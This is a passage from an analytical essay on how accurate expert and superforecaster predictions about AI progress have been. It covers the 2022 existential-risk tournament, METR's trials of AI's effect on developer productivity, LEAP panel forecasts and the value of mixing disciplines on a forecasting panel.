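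Suppose the true value is 10 and two economists forecast 14 and 16. Their average is 15, so the group's squared error is 25. This equals the average of their individual squared errors (16 and 36, which average 26) minus the variance of their forecasts, which is 1. If a historian who forecasts 8 replaces the second economist, the average forecast falls to 11 and the group's squared error falls to 1, because the individual squared errors average 10 and the variance is 9.

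Some of that gain comes from the historian being closer to the truth, but her forecast also helps because it errs in the opposite direction from the economists'. If she had said 4, she would have been as wrong as the second economist, and the group's error would still have been 1. A forecast of 14 improves when averaged with any forecast between −2 and 14. A colleague on the opposite side of the truth can therefore miss by up to three times as much and still improve the forecast, while one on the same side has to miss by less.

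Mixing disciplines therefore improves an average only if the disciplines err differently. The variance in forecasts comes from disagreement within each field and disagreement between the fields' averages, and a panel from one field already benefits from the first. LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave much the same forecasts, so averaging across them adds little. Mixing fields can help more on questions like economic growth under rapid AI progress, where the computer scientists forecast 5% a year and the economists 3%.

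The formula applies to averages of answers to the same question. Most organisers publish medians, which usually behave similarly but don't follow it exactly. The formula also doesn't cover the automated debt claim, where the lawyer supplied an estimate that the engineer and the economist could not.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put superforecasters and domain experts on the same teams. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

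The organisers' publications give different numbers of superforecasters and experts. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The full tournament report lists 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. The full report must be right, since Hadshar's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk. The experts were 32 AI specialists, 15 people who study long-run risks in general, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and nine in climate.

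Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

1. Participants forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the subjects. They discussed their forecasts and revised them.
3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, who argued and revised again.
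4. Each team read other teams' forecasts and made its final revisions.

Participants could win prizes for accurate short-range forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better. For dates after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2100. In the first two rows, the expert forecasts are those of the AI specialists.

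| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 1% | 6% |

Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Geologists and astronomers have a long record of such events, so the two groups could start from the same base rate. They had no such record for AI, and the experts' forecast of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

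Four months of discussion hardly changed this. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Participants blamed the format too. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody among the experts on his team with substantial expertise in machine learning. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, another participant described spending about 90 minutes on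 a single pandemic question, then usually waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the details.

The teams may not have stayed very mixed either. Another reader there quoted dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those rates applied to all 169 participants, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts would have remained, so the remaining experts would often have been outnumbered in the stage designed to let the two groups learn from each other.

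People who were less worried about AI seemed to get better reciprocal scores. Among the AI experts, the five who best predicted other people's answers gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, against 3% for all the AI experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Many superforecasters already knew one another's views, so a good reciprocal score may reflect knowing the other forecasters as much as judgement.

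### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (the larger count probably treats each date as a separate question). Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

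Every group underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
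| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

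On hydrogen, the superforecasters' squared error was 9 and the experts' was 16. Averaging the two medians gives $4.00, with a squared error of 12.25, which is worse than the superforecasters' median alone. On the AI results, averaging the groups' forecasts gives the events about a 17% chance, which is worse than the experts' forecast alone. Both groups erred in the same direction each time, so the average's accuracy falls between theirs. Averaging is still useful to an organiser who does not know beforehand which group to trust, because it protects her from choosing the worse one.

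Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the two types of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the group to roughly the top sixth. But the institute's summary does not compare the medians of mixed panels with those of same-sized panels drawn from only one group, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from mixing.

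Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median forecast did slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or figures that move slowly. On AI, where things moved quickly, forecasters needed to know which trend to extend.

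Superforecasters' predictions had also been the furthest below the actual results in Jacob Steinhardt's earlier test. Sarma and colleagues add that the best-calibrated forecasts there came from Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and from the crowd on Metaculus. Anyone can join Metaculus, so its crowd is somewhat mixed, but people who enjoy AI questions choose to answer them. The crowd may have done well because of its members' interest in AI rather than their variety.

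Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with tournament participants' beliefs about long-term risk, so these scores don't show who is right about extinction. A larger set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### A trial that two fields misjudged

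In 2025, economists and machine learning experts forecast the result of the same AI trial, and the result was known within months. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the trial, run by METR, in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task.

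Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the trial's result. The economists were mostly academics and doctoral students, and the machine learning experts came from universities and leading AI companies. All read a detailed description of the trial, including how many developers had used AI tools before, and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer.

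| Source | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

By the formula, the second field contributed very little. If the time needed without AI is 1, the economists forecast a time with AI of 0.61, the machine learning experts forecast 0.62, and the actual time was 1.19. The average of the two forecasts has a squared error of about 0.33. The variance between them is 0.000025, so consulting both fields instead of one removed less than a ten-thousandth of the squared error.

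The two fields had probably drawn on the same evidence. Earlier experiments had found that AI tools made programmers 21% or 56% faster, but on artificial tasks, such as writing a simple web server from scratch. The developers in the trial knew their projects thoroughly and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues think all three contributed to the slowdown.

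Adding people who maintain large software projects might not have corrected the panel's forecast. The developers were such people, and their forecast was the least wrong, but it also had the wrong sign. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most, so they could have told a panel where AI was most likely to be useful, even though they misjudged its average effect.

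The trial tests the forecasts on only one question, and with 16 developers its answer is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even the lower end is 40 percentage points from both fields' forecasts.

### What METR has measured since

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the others. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and METR considers both unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some of their tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore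 missed the work on which AI saves the most time, so the true saving was probably larger.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and got much bigger numbers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their output had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. People usually overrate the help they get, as the first trial showed. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

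METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two models, so it does not measure the total benefit of using AI, but a tool that nearly doubles the speed of people who already have AI assistance is very unlikely to be slowing them down.

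A 38% cut in time means working about 1.6 times as fast. The experts' forecast was badly wrong for early 2025 but may be close to the truth, or even too low, for the end of 2026. They seem to have predicted the technology's direction correctly but got the date wrong. Such a forecast counts as a plain failure when scored on a question with a fixed date, but it might have been useful to a government planning a five-year training programme.

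### LEAP's forecasts against events

LEAP has been running only since June 2025, so few of its questions have resolved. But actual results have already passed some of the forecasts or come close.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
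| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

The first miss is less dramatic than it looks because the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's article. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore about two problems solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. Still, progress that the median expert expected to take five years took a few weeks. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, but nobody yet knows whether those forecasters will do well on other questions.

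Mixing the groups could not have helped in forecasting METR's time horizon, because their forecasts were similar. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public, both close to the experts' figure. Stronger models have come out since the May measurement, so the final time horizon will probably be above all three forecasts.

A new panel's early results will include too many forecasts that were too low, because those errors show up sooner. If experts forecast a score of 33% in 2030 and AI reaches it in 2025, the error is clear immediately, whereas a forecast that was too high can't be confirmed as wrong until 2030. The tournament's 38 questions largely avoid this bias because most had fixed dates, and they also show that forecasters underestimated AI.

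### The Millennium Prize forecasts

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which collected answers between 18 August and 15 September 2025, included a question on the Millennium Prize Problems. All four expert groups, the superforecasters and the public gave largely similar forecasts, though panellists from different fields reached them for different reasons. Individual forecasts varied far more. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

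The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems within "a year or year and a half". The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which is about the equations of fluid flow. The doubters noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. Some doubted that current types of AI system could ever develop the new concepts the problems seemed to require.

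OpenAI published its solution to Navier–Stokes on 8 September 2026. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Hassabis had named the right problem and missed the date by only a couple of months, though a rival company solved it first. The people who knew most about the problems had correctly judged how hard they were, but that knowledge helped them little in judging how fast AI would improve.

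The forecasts may still score well. The Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, and in the one earlier case the gap was more than seven years. If the resolution criteria require the award, the answer for 2027 will be no, and the experts' 10% will score an excellent 0.01. If a correct solution is enough, the same 10% scores 0.81 and the 20% for 2030 scores 0.64. Several doubters gave low numbers because of the waiting period, while others doubted AI's abilities. The median combines these two unrelated claims, and the final score will not show which one was sound.

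### 2050 or 2027

Panellists' views have changed only a little between waves. When LEAP repeated its question about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, 74% of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer on the ten-point scale, 15% moved up by more than a point, and 11% moved down. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters moved further, and their most common answer shifted from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

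Superforecasters were usually more cautious than the experts in LEAP's first surveys. By the spring of 2026, they expected both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon earlier than the experts did, so using them to balance the experts' enthusiasm on a panel would now have the opposite effect.

In the round that closed on 11 May 2026, the median expert's date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which moved its forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast for AI that can replace the best researchers had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

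The difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap. LEAP's AGI has to beat nine in ten professionals on most of their non-physical tasks, while the AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will beat the very best people. LEAP also has a cost limit and a vote by panellists, which could delay the date by some years. But the median LEAP expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while the AI Futures Project thinks its more demanding target may well be met in 2027.

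Some of the gap comes from what happened between May and November, including the Navier–Stokes solution. The update's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Five days before the update, METR had published an assessment of this kind of speedup at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which is another reason to treat such self-reports carefully.

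The finding surprised specialists too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Nobody outside Anthropic could have forecast the acceleration well from public information, since the most capable models were unreleased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is also hard to check, because it states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For questions like this, one employee who could speak freely would probably improve a forecast more than an expert from another discipline would.

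The end of 2027 will provide a partial test of the AI Futures Project's forecast. If AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks by then, the author who gave this a 65% chance will have a Brier score of about 0.12, and the one who gave it 35% will have about 0.42. If it does not, the scores swap. Anyone at 50%, the middle of the group's range, will score 0.25 either way. One outcome cannot show whether forecasts between 35% and 65% were good, but the event happening would be strong evidence against a forecast of 1%.

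### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have put the same AI questions to a mixed panel and to single-field panels, and then scored them all. The tournament compared superforecasters with experts, METR compared two fields on one question, and LEAP has compared fields mainly on forecasts that have not come due. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review that tried to find every study comparing experts with skilled generalists, found surprisingly few. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In the others, the experts often had goals besides accuracy, or were too few to produce a good combined forecast.

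The Forecasting Research Institute could run a version of the missing study without collecting new forecasts. It could draw thousands of simulated panels of ten from the tournament's participants, some all superforecasters, some all experts and some half and half, and score each panel's median on the 38 questions. It should use the first-stage forecasts, which were made before the groups had read one another's arguments. Comparing the second stage with the third would then show whether having the two groups discuss the questions together improved accuracy beyond combining their forecasts.

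The answer would probably be imprecise. Suppose mixed panels improve the Brier score by 0.02 on average, and the improvement has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. A standard test would need about 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 38 questions, the average improvement would have to be about 0.045 to have the same chance of being detected. LEAP asks five or six questions a month, so it would need about three years to ask 200, and longer for them all to resolve.

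Testing whether specialists forecast better when each estimates the probability of one step towards an event would require different data. An organiser would have to collect separate probabilities for capability, adoption and law, as in the debt-claim example, and ask a second panel for the overall probability directly. She would have to do this for many events, most of them small enough to be settled within a year or two, such as whether a particular hospital group will let software sign off routine scans.
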